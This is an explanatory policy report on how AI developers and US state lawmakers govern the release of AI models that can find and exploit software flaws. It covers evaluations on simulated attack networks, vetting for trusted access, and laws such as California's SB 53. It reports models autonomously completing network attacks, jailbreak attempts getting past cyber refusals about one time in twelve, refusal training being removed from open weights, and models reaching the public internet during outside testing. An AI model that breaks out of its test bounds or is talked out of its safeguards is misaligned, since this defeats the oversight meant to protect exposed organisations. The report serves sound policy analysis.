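# Regulating the release of AI models with dual-use cyber capabilities, and what a consultative process would need

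## What is a dual-use cyber capability, and why is releasing it a public question?

A dual-use cyber capability is an ability, such as finding flaws in program code, that helps both the people who defend computer systems and the people who attack them. The term comes from arms control, where it has a narrower sense. CFG's *Double-edged tech*, a brief from a European think tank, defines dual-use items as goods, software and technology with both civilian and military purposes. It takes this definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement that 42 countries recognise. In computer security, a defender and an attacker may type the same request, and neither needs to be military.

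AI models became seriously useful for this work in 2026. On 7 April the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, and gave it only to selected organisations because it could find and exploit software flaws. Its rival OpenAI soon offered GPT-5.5, a model of similar ability, to every customer, and relied on safeguards to limit misuse, such as refusals, filters on requests and answers, and account monitoring. In *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation*, the security writer Uren (2026) expected the US government to eventually want consistent release policies in place of rules that each company makes for itself. Governments have reacted case by case, and lawmakers are still drafting binding rules. The dispute is about cyber-capable models, those whose dual-use ability is strong enough to make their release a security question.

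A developer cannot simply release a model's defensive capabilities without the offensive ones. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gives an example in *Navigating Dual-Use* of a question about a common kind of memory error that a researcher and a state hacking group might ask in the same words. A hostile user can also lie about the purpose, or split a harmful job into pieces that each look harmless. Any rule for refusing requests will therefore turn away some defenders and help some attackers, and whoever writes the rule has to decide how much of each error to accept.

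### One flaw, from discovery to repair

A document viewer that runs on millions of machines may contain a mistake its programmers never noticed. If someone can abuse the mistake, it is a vulnerability. A working way to abuse the vulnerability is an exploit, and a change to the software that removes the vulnerability is a patch. While the people responsible for the viewer do not know about the vulnerability, no patch exists, and it is called a zero-day.

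A model helps attackers and defenders equally in finding a vulnerability, because both are running the same search, but attackers keep the flaws they find to themselves. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 vulnerabilities after Anthropic gave it access to Mythos Preview, according to Uren. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* reports that Paul Chichester, director of operations at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the British government was finding flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find.

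A defender who finds a flaw reports it under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, telling the software's maintainer privately and publishing after an agreed time for repair. A model can write the report and gather evidence that the flaw is real. Attackers have no use for this step but gain from every day it lasts, because the process relies on nobody else finding the flaw in the meantime. Models make it more likely that someone else will. Uren describes how Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, used older commercial and open-weight models to independently rediscover bugs that Mythos had found.

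Next the maintainer writes the patch. A model can draft and test it, but someone who knows the program still has to judge whether the change breaks anything else. Publishing the patch reveals to attackers that a flaw existed and roughly where it was. Attackers used to need time to turn that information into an exploit. The *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Singapore's cyber security agency (CSA), warns that the newest models can reportedly cut the time needed to find a flaw and build an exploit from months to hours.

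Installing the patch is the last step, and attackers gain most at this stage because the flaw is public but many machines are still unpatched. Irregular therefore suggests that a provider might refuse to write exploits for very recently published flaws while allowing them for old ones that most systems have already patched. Governments have pushed for faster patching. In May the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was considering cutting the default deadline for patching government systems from three weeks to as little as three days when a flaw is already under attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that by December the NCSC was telling British organisations to patch within hours. Faster patching helps, but it depends on testing, staff and permission to restart machines in use, and a model can do little about the last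 two.

### What a developer can take back

Only the developer's staff and testers can use a model that is in internal use, and the developer can shut it down completely. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it was not good enough at keeping to what it was authorised to do, and released GPT-6.2 Astra instead in November. Internal use can still affect outsiders. OpenAI has disclosed that its models reached the public internet during tests by outside evaluators.

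Trusted access gives vetted users a model, or a less restricted version of one, that the public cannot use. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber work this way. The developer runs the model on machines it controls, so it can close one account or end the whole programme. But it cannot take back the flaws participants have already found or the exploits they have already written.

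The developer of a public service can also ban users, tighten filters or take the model down, but it has far more accounts to watch. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it assesses as higher risk, and that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to talk it out of its cyber rules, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve attempts still got through. A developer can also withdraw an ability it has already offered, though this makes some defensive work harder. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened the defaults again for GPT-6.2, and conceded that this restricts some legitimate vulnerability research and leaves the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

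Companies often move through these forms in steps, a practice called staged release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to some cybersecurity customers and then to other paying customers, but not to free users, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

These steps end when a developer publishes a model's weights, the parameters that anyone can then download and run privately. Open weights have real benefits: data stays in-house, researchers can study the model, and no provider can change or retire it. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer permanently loses the power to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model. A model trained to refuse harmful requests keeps that training after it is downloaded, but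 users who hold the weights can often undo it easily. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, published the weights of its model Kimi K3 after the model had completed a simulated attack on a company network in a test.

### What the strongest models do in tests

One of AISI's two main measures of cyber ability is a suite of short, self-contained tasks, each labelled with the time a human expert would need. AISI uses a model's success rates to estimate its time horizon, the length of task it completes with a given reliability, usually 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that the leading horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling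 every 4.7 months. Over a year, the horizon would grow about threefold at the first rate and about sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

It is hard to say by how much. AISI had experts time only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated times for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes twelve, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI caps each task at 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) to keep results comparable, so the results understate what the models can do.

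The second method is the cyber range, a simulated network that a model must attack from start to finish without human help. One range, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Another, "Cooling Tower", involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, 2026). Both ranges have planted weaknesses and no defenders, so AISI limited its claim in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered.

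AISI spent five months building a harder test, "Zero Energy", with help from the security company SpecterOps and the NCSC. It has separate corporate, management and research domains, stronger controls and no planted attack route. The model has to obtain a scrambled copy of the password of the research domain's chief administrator. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would do this, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI published the results on 1 December, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts.

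| Range | Model | Complete attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | AISI |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | TechInformed |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | Mathur |
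| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 (a twelfth run broke off for an unrelated fault) | Mathur |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Mathur |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168; its fastest took the five hours reported in headlines. Help Net Security lists reasons for caution about these results. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI responded to alerts, and one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons. A configuration error also let the models reach internal services from the start. The runs are good evidence that a model can work out its own path through a carefully built network, but, as Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said, they are not evidence that it could do so unnoticed. He also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models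 could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly encounters.

Other tests point the same way, though they also have limits. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, reported in June that models' performance varied a great deal from run to run, that they lost track of what they were doing in long attacks, and that they left warning signs when defences were active. The Astra results supersede the first two findings, at least on one range, but do not test the third, because nobody was monitoring Zero Energy. On real systems, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra later found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used products, which are now going through disclosure, but Infobae reports that it did not breach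 the 15 hardest targets.

Such abilities may stay behind a company's controls for only months. AISI found that leading open-weight models matched closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier, and Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. That forecast may be a little overconfident, because AISI compared models from before Mythos and warned that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the later jumps. The evidence from Kimi K3 is mixed. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dates the model's release to 16 July, about three months after Mythos first completed The Last Ones. But in that assessment, leading US models built full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

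### Who lives with the result

The developer and its customers agree on the terms of a release, but most of the people it affects are not party to that agreement. Software maintainers receive the vulnerability reports and have to write the patches. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned in spring of a "vulnerability patch wave", and Uren expects one with every new generation of models. Utilities are also affected, because they run the kind of equipment that Cooling Tower imitates. According to Pinsent Masons, the UK's financial regulator warned a day before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that such models were exposing existing weaknesses in firms' resilience.

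Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, worry most about organisations with mediocre security plans, including small businesses, nonprofits and local governments. Hospitals can be in a similar position. The NCSC's advice to disconnect internet-facing systems that nobody can patch is harder to follow in a ward that depends on old equipment than in an office.

Foreign governments are also outsiders to these release decisions. Singapore issued its advisory eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos, and New Zealand's NCSC, with *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) followed within the month. In late November, an AI-assisted attack disabled online systems of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions and cut millions of people off from benefits services, according to Qubit's *Öt óra kellett az OpenAI modelljének*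 (2026). The government has not named the attacker, so the attack is not yet evidence for or against any company's release decision.

Holding a model back also affects third parties. Firefox users benefited from Mozilla's access to Mythos, while users of software whose maintainers had no access missed out. Uren doubts that staggered access achieves much, because an expert with an older model can do nearly as much as a novice with a new one. Provos's work supports him on finding bugs, but later evidence on attacking a whole network supports him less. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, and its successor solved it in every run it finished.

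### Being told, being heard and having a veto

Suppose a company plans to release a cyber-capable model in three weeks, and the date matters to the maintainers of a widely used program. If the company informs them, they learn the date and perhaps what the model found in their code. If it consults them, it must hear them before it decides and respond to what they say. They might object that three weeks is too short to deal with forty open reports, but the company may still release on schedule after responding. If it needs their consent, they can stop the release by refusing.

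Under licensing, the law forbids release until an authority approves it, as export-control law already does for some dual-use goods. The authority may consult the maintainers, but unless the law requires it to, they may never hear of the application. Pre-release review, in which a government or outside body examines the model first, can be combined with any of these arrangements but doesn't guarantee any of them. Ball and Frazier, for example, propose that companies voluntarily let CAISI test a model two or three weeks before general release, and that CAISI pass serious findings to CISA, which would help exposed organisations prepare. Those organisations would be better informed than they are now, but they would have no say in the release date.

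Requiring consent from everyone affected is unworkable, because that includes nearly everyone who runs software, and any one of them could block a release. Consultation avoids the veto, but the information it requires is dangerous to share. Maintainers most need to know which programs the model can break and how, which is also what attackers would most like to learn. Ball and Frazier see the same danger in sharing with government, and want CISA to guard information about models as carefully as it guards private vulnerability reports. A consultation on a cyber-capable model would probably have to begin in private with the few people who can fix the vulnerable programs, as coordinated disclosure does.

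## How do AI companies decide who gets these models?

AI companies make this decision in two stages. They first test a model to judge whether its cyber ability is dangerous enough to need special treatment, using levels they define. If it is, they decide who may use the model and with which safeguards. The companies write the rules for both stages, though the US government now takes part in reviewing some users of Anthropic's models.

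### When a model counts as dangerous

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer must test a model further, protect it more strongly or restrict it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it can automate either a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected target or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if, given tools but no human help, it can find zero-days in many hardened critical systems and build working exploits for them. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

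At High, OpenAI must tighten security around the model during development and put safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it. It also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company. At Critical, OpenAI must stop developing the model until it has specified safeguards adequate for that level. These requirements concern what OpenAI calls severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

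OpenAI makes this decision internally. Its staff run automated tests and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, judges the planned safeguards, and recommends either releasing the model or doing more work. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. The group may ask independent experts for an opinion, but the experts have no vote.

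OpenAI also allows itself to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. It would first have to confirm that this had happened and conclude that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

GPT-6 Astra was the first real test of the Critical level. OpenAI said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. Eleven days later, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold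 and said the model needed stronger safeguards. It then released Astra in stages.

The threshold had some effect, since OpenAI publicly applied its most serious label to its own product before releasing it. But OpenAI was also rewriting the rules while the first model to trigger them was nearly ready. A company in that position can decide what "good enough" means after it has seen the model, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a change was meant to improve the rules or to suit the company.

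Other companies set different thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, compared its members' thresholds in February in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Most members worry about models that let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that carry out complete attacks by themselves. But their criteria differ so much that the same model could cross one company's threshold and not another's. Amazon asks whether a model would materially help someone with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Meta asks whether a model can break into a well-protected corporate network without help, and separately whether it can exploit critical zero-days in popular software before defenders patch them.

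In January, the Frontier Model Forum recorded Anthropic's threshold as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Examples included finding new chains of zero-day exploits and running large, hard-to-detect intrusions. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, so that wording may be out of date. Its model releases are a clearer guide to its current practice.

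The meaning of that sentence depends mostly on how "significantly" is defined, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers have not agreed on a definition. Developers also disagree about which security practices make a target well protected. The thresholds mostly concern unskilled attackers and generally leave out state-backed expert groups, which may gain less from a model but can do far more damage with what they gain.

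### Who checks the company's judgment

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI decides whether outside evaluators check its conclusions. It brings them in when it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and when suitable evaluators are available.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company would go further and admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In principle, an embedded evaluator could watch how the company interprets a word like "significantly" before the decision is final.

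The pledges have not visibly changed who gets access. Both companies describe their access programmes in detail, and in the descriptions available around the start of December, embedded evaluators had no part in choosing users. The descriptions do not show whether any evaluator has started work.

### Project Glasswing: by invitation

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April together with Claude Mythos Preview. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, wrote that day that Anthropic believed the software industry needed time to prepare, because models with similar abilities would soon spread to developers who might be less careful. Glasswing was supposed to give defenders a head start.

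Anthropic chose the users. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The credits mattered because the model was expensive, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

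The published criterion did little more than describe the kind of organisation Anthropic wanted. WaveSpeed, a vendor whose blog quotes Anthropic's documentation, reported that access was by invitation only, with no way to sign up. Because nobody could apply, there were no refusals to appeal, and a maintainer whom Anthropic had overlooked had no formal way to point this out.

In June, after partners in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes several weeks of work with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government before the expansion. This was a form of consultation, but Anthropic chose whom to consult and still chose the new members.

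An invitation list is quick to set up, and a company can watch 50 organisations much more closely than 50,000. But such a list favours organisations the company already knows, and much of the world's software depends on small projects that may not be on any company's list.

### Trusted Access for Cyber: by application

OpenAI instead offered a public model and let defenders apply for a version that refuses fewer requests. Its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and in April OpenAI added further tiers for people willing to prove they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

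According to OpenAI, the programme had three levels by June. Every customer could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards to review code, write patches and think through likely threats. Approved defenders could also use it to analyse malicious software and confirm that a reported vulnerability was real. The third level was a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for authorised attacks such as penetration tests, in which a company hires people to break into its own network. OpenAI required stronger verification for this model.

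In August OpenAI reorganised the programme under the name Daybreak, with a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for advanced security assessments, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reported. An individual who wants Blue access now goes through several steps:

1. The applicant buys an eligible paid plan and turns on extra account security, including a physical security key. A passkey stored on a phone does not count.
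2. The applicant proves their identity. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government ID and a "know your customer" check like the ones banks use.
3. OpenAI reviews the application.
4. After approval, the user switches Daybreak on when making a request. Otherwise the standard safeguards apply.

The identity check makes it harder for an attacker to pose as a defender, and the security key makes it harder to steal a real defender's account.

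OpenAI publishes the factors it weighs in its review, but not how much each one counts: identity and trust, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last factor could easily favour a large security company over a volunteer who maintains one important library, although OpenAI also offers subsidised access to open-source maintainers, nonprofits and operators of critical infrastructure. The contract also requires organisations to cover OpenAI's costs if someone uses their access in breach of the terms and harms a third party, and the usual cap on a customer's liability does not apply. A bank can probably accept that clause more easily than a small charity can.

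A refused applicant has little recourse. They can repeat the identity check if the system offers another attempt, but OpenAI states that its support staff cannot override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. The applicant therefore may not know what to correct.

OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed Blue access from the individual accounts it affected. It apologised and accepted that the error was its own, but asked those users to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval.

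### Fable and Mythos: one model, two sets of safeguards

In June Anthropic began releasing its strongest model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted partners. *Behold Mythos!*, published on the education site DeepLearning.AI, describes the two as the same model with different limits. US export controls temporarily interrupted access to Mythos 5. Anthropic has kept the split in the current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

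Fable has safeguards that block or weaken its help in risky areas, including cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic can therefore sell the model's general abilities to everyone and vet only the people who want the dangerous ones, instead of having to choose between releasing the model and withholding it.

Ordinary users lose little on a test of scientific computing tasks, for which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos. Anthropic attributes such gaps to Fable's safeguards intervening. But Anthropic lists only the Mythos scores for its cybersecurity tests, so defenders can't tell from this comparison how much worse Fable would be at defensive work.

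Anthropic now admits security users through a three-tier application process, described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Each tier includes Mythos and loosens the safeguards by a different amount.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
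| Red Team Access | Authorised break-ins, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and flight controls | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Anthropic's criteria are much more specific than OpenAI's. For example, a security testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm with neither can still qualify if it has been registered for at least a year and employs at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. It must also describe its services publicly and show evidence of recent work, such as a report with the client's details removed. Applicants can check most of these criteria themselves before applying. Independent researchers cannot get Red Team Access, however skilled they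 are.

Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the Specialized tier. Glasswing members move into this tier without new approval for current models, so organisations that Anthropic first invited now have the access that is hardest to get by application.

An October version of Anthropic's programme page also gave reasons the company might refuse an organisation. Anthropic considered whether a government could compel the organisation to hand over its access, and was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The December version has more detail about evidence but no longer includes these reasons. Anthropic may still apply them, in which case a foreign company could meet every technical requirement on the page and be refused for a reason that is not listed there.

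Anthropic lets a refused applicant keep any lower tier they qualified for and apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. This is more generous than OpenAI's process, but Anthropic describes no way to appeal to a separate reviewer. It alone decides whether to withdraw access when it sees activity that breaks its policies.

### GPT-6 Astra: public model, restricted cyber features

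OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra resembles Anthropic's split between public and restricted versions, except that OpenAI's two versions share a name. Customers can use Astra for ordinary work with standard safeguards, but to get fewer refusals on security tasks, they generally have to belong to an organisation with Red approval. Blue approval is enough for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but by itself it doesn't change how Astra responds. OpenAI says it is working to change this.

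A Blue user inside an organisation with Red approval can get reduced refusals from the original Astra. OpenAI is stricter with the later GPT-6.2 Astra, requiring Red access for the request itself. Access to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model from November, is more restricted still. An organisation with Red approval needs a further approval to use it, and OpenAI must first verify the organisation's security setup.

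OpenAI also chooses who gets Red, weighing the same four factors as for the rest of Daybreak. Individuals cannot apply, though OpenAI says it may give some of them access as an exception. It does not publish the grounds for doing so. An organisation can ask its contact at OpenAI whether it is eligible, but the programme's overview describes no appeal. Approved users can report to support when the model blocks a clearly defensive request, but people OpenAI never approved have no comparable recourse.

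### What vetting costs

Vetting, like a rule for refusing requests, lets some attackers in and turns some defenders away. A hypothetical example shows how lopsided the numbers can be.

Suppose 100,000 people apply for a trusted access programme and 10 of them are malicious. Suppose also that the vetting is good, stopping 90% of malicious applicants and wrongly rejecting only 5% of honest ones. The programme would stop 9 attackers and let 1 through, but it would also reject about 5,000 defenders, or roughly 555 for every attacker stopped.

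Even with better vetting, the company would reject far more defenders than attackers, because attackers are so rare among the applicants. If it cut its error rate for honest applicants from 5% to 1%, it would still reject about 1,000 defenders, or 111 for each attacker.

This could still be a good trade. One attacker with a strong enough model might do more damage than the 5,000 rejected defenders would have prevented, particularly since they can still use the public model. The trade is worse if those defenders include maintainers of widely used software.

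If every rejected applicant can try once more, and the second check is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first check's, the number of honest applicants without access falls from about 5,000 to about 250. The expected number of attackers admitted rises from 1 to 1.9. On these numbers, a second chance looks very attractive, as long as one extra attacker would not be catastrophic.

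But in practice, mistakes in repeated checks are not independent. A small firm that fails because its testers have no certificates will fail again next week for the same reason, while an attacker may use the week to forge better papers. The Frontier Model Forum warns that applicants can fabricate credentials and that smaller organisations may lack the resources to satisfy strict vetting. The small firm needs a reviewer who can consider evidence that the form did not ask for, and an appeal could provide one.

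Neither company says on its programme page how many applicants it has refused or how many of those refusals it later found to be wrong. Outsiders therefore cannot replace the invented numbers with real ones or tell whether a stricter tier has stopped any attackers.

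## Why are binding rules expected to follow what companies already do?

Uren expects the US government to eventually want consistent release policies. If it does, many people expect lawmakers to start from what the companies already do. There are at least five separate reasons to expect this, and some are much better than others.

### Why lawmakers might start from company practice

A developer sees a new ability before anyone else because it has the model. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. They defend a California law that lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and has government bodies check it.

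Models also change faster than statutes, as John Bailey argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the Washington think tank AEI. New York's legislature, for example, passed an AI safety bill in June 2025 that takes effect in January 2027, about 19 months later. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task leading models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about sixteenfold over those 19 months, and a limit fitted to the models of June 2025 would be badly out of date when it took effect.

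Another reason is that regulators may lack the staff, computing power and access to judge models themselves. Rajeev Gupta, co-founder of the company Cowbell, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* that the government "simply isn't equipped" to oversee these models alone. That is one businessman's opinion, and he gave no figures. AISI is a partial counterexample, since it had the expertise to build Zero Energy, though it needed outside help. The point about access is stronger, because even a regulator with excellent staff can't test a model it doesn't have. In April, the law firm CMS wrote in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that it was unclear whether the European Commission's AI Office had been able to use Mythos.

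Lawmakers can also copy existing practice when they write rules. Legislators wrote in the findings of California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as a best practice, but that some reported too little. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, says SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". At the federal level, Infosecurity Magazine found that the voluntary review in Executive Order 14409 closely echoes Project Glasswing.

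Finally, firms prefer rules they already meet. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 partly because it would "formalize practices" that it and its main rivals already followed. Anthropic also argued that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back on safety work. OpenAI went further in June 2026 when, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), it proposed writing the state laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then stopping states from regulating separately. A company that already complies has little to change under such a law, while large rivals that don't comply have to catch up. This explains why some companies ask for these laws, but not why legislators agree to them.

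### California: from a promise to a duty

California copied a practice companies already had, which was writing safety frameworks such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. According to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53*, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 jointly committed to publish such frameworks.

California's legislature first tried to go well beyond this. Its 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk, required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and created a state board to write further rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) quotes his objection that regulation has to "keep pace with the technology itself". He then asked a group of experts for recommendations, and on 29 September 2025, 16 months after the Seoul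 summit, he signed SB 53, which follows some of them.

SB 53 applies mainly to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a developer must:

1. publish a safety framework and comply with it;
2. publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification;
3. publish a report with each new model, summarising its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators;
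4. send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally;
5. report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

The law therefore added penalties, deadlines and whistleblower protection to what companies were already doing. The internal-use summaries, however, were new. The draft bill would have required developers to publish risk assessments of models they used only internally, and in July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that no major developer did this. The final law requires only confidential summaries.

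Legislators made many other concessions before the law passed. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they removed independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and took away the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. The law still sets no standard for what a framework must achieve.

SB 53's coverage of cyber-capable models is in one respect narrower than the company practice it codifies. Most companies' cyber thresholds cover models that help unskilled people carry out sophisticated attacks. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one of a few listed causes. The list includes expert-level help to a human only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It includes a cyberattack if the model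 acts "with no meaningful human oversight". If a criminal directs a model through an attack on a power grid, the harm appears to fall outside the definition, however large.

The reporting rule has a similar gap. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If someone stole the weights of a developer's strongest hacking model, the developer would have no duty to report the theft under that rule until someone was hurt. By then, warning the people who run vulnerable systems would be much less useful.

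### New York and Illinois: copying the copy

New York's legislature also began with a stricter bill. As passed in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act barred large developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required annual outside audits and protected employees who reported dangers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Governor Kathy Hochul's complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the bill in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it.

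The amended act, which Governor Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, takes most of its definitions and duties from California's law. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, shows that the amendments removed the deployment ban, the audits and the section on employees. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's. It also added a duty to register with the state's financial regulator and help pay its costs, and it let the regulator write further rules. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that the governor had wanted a complete rewrite and that legislators won some provisions back.

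Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law built on the same template. But Illinois restored the audit requirement that California and New York had dropped.

| Law | Signed | In force | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | None | $1 million per violation |
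| New York RAISE Act | December 2025, amended March 2026 | January 2027 | None | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | Annual, from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Trade groups told Illinois legislators that audits were premature because there were no certified auditors or agreed methods. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) replies that delaying the requirement until 2028 leaves time to develop both, and that the requirement itself will encourage people to become auditors. This is plausible, and the rule would then create the practice, whereas rules usually follow what companies already do.

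However, the auditor only has to check whether the developer followed its own framework, not whether the framework is any good. If a company promises only that it "may" consult outside experts, the auditor has almost nothing to check.

### The European Union: the law came first, the details later

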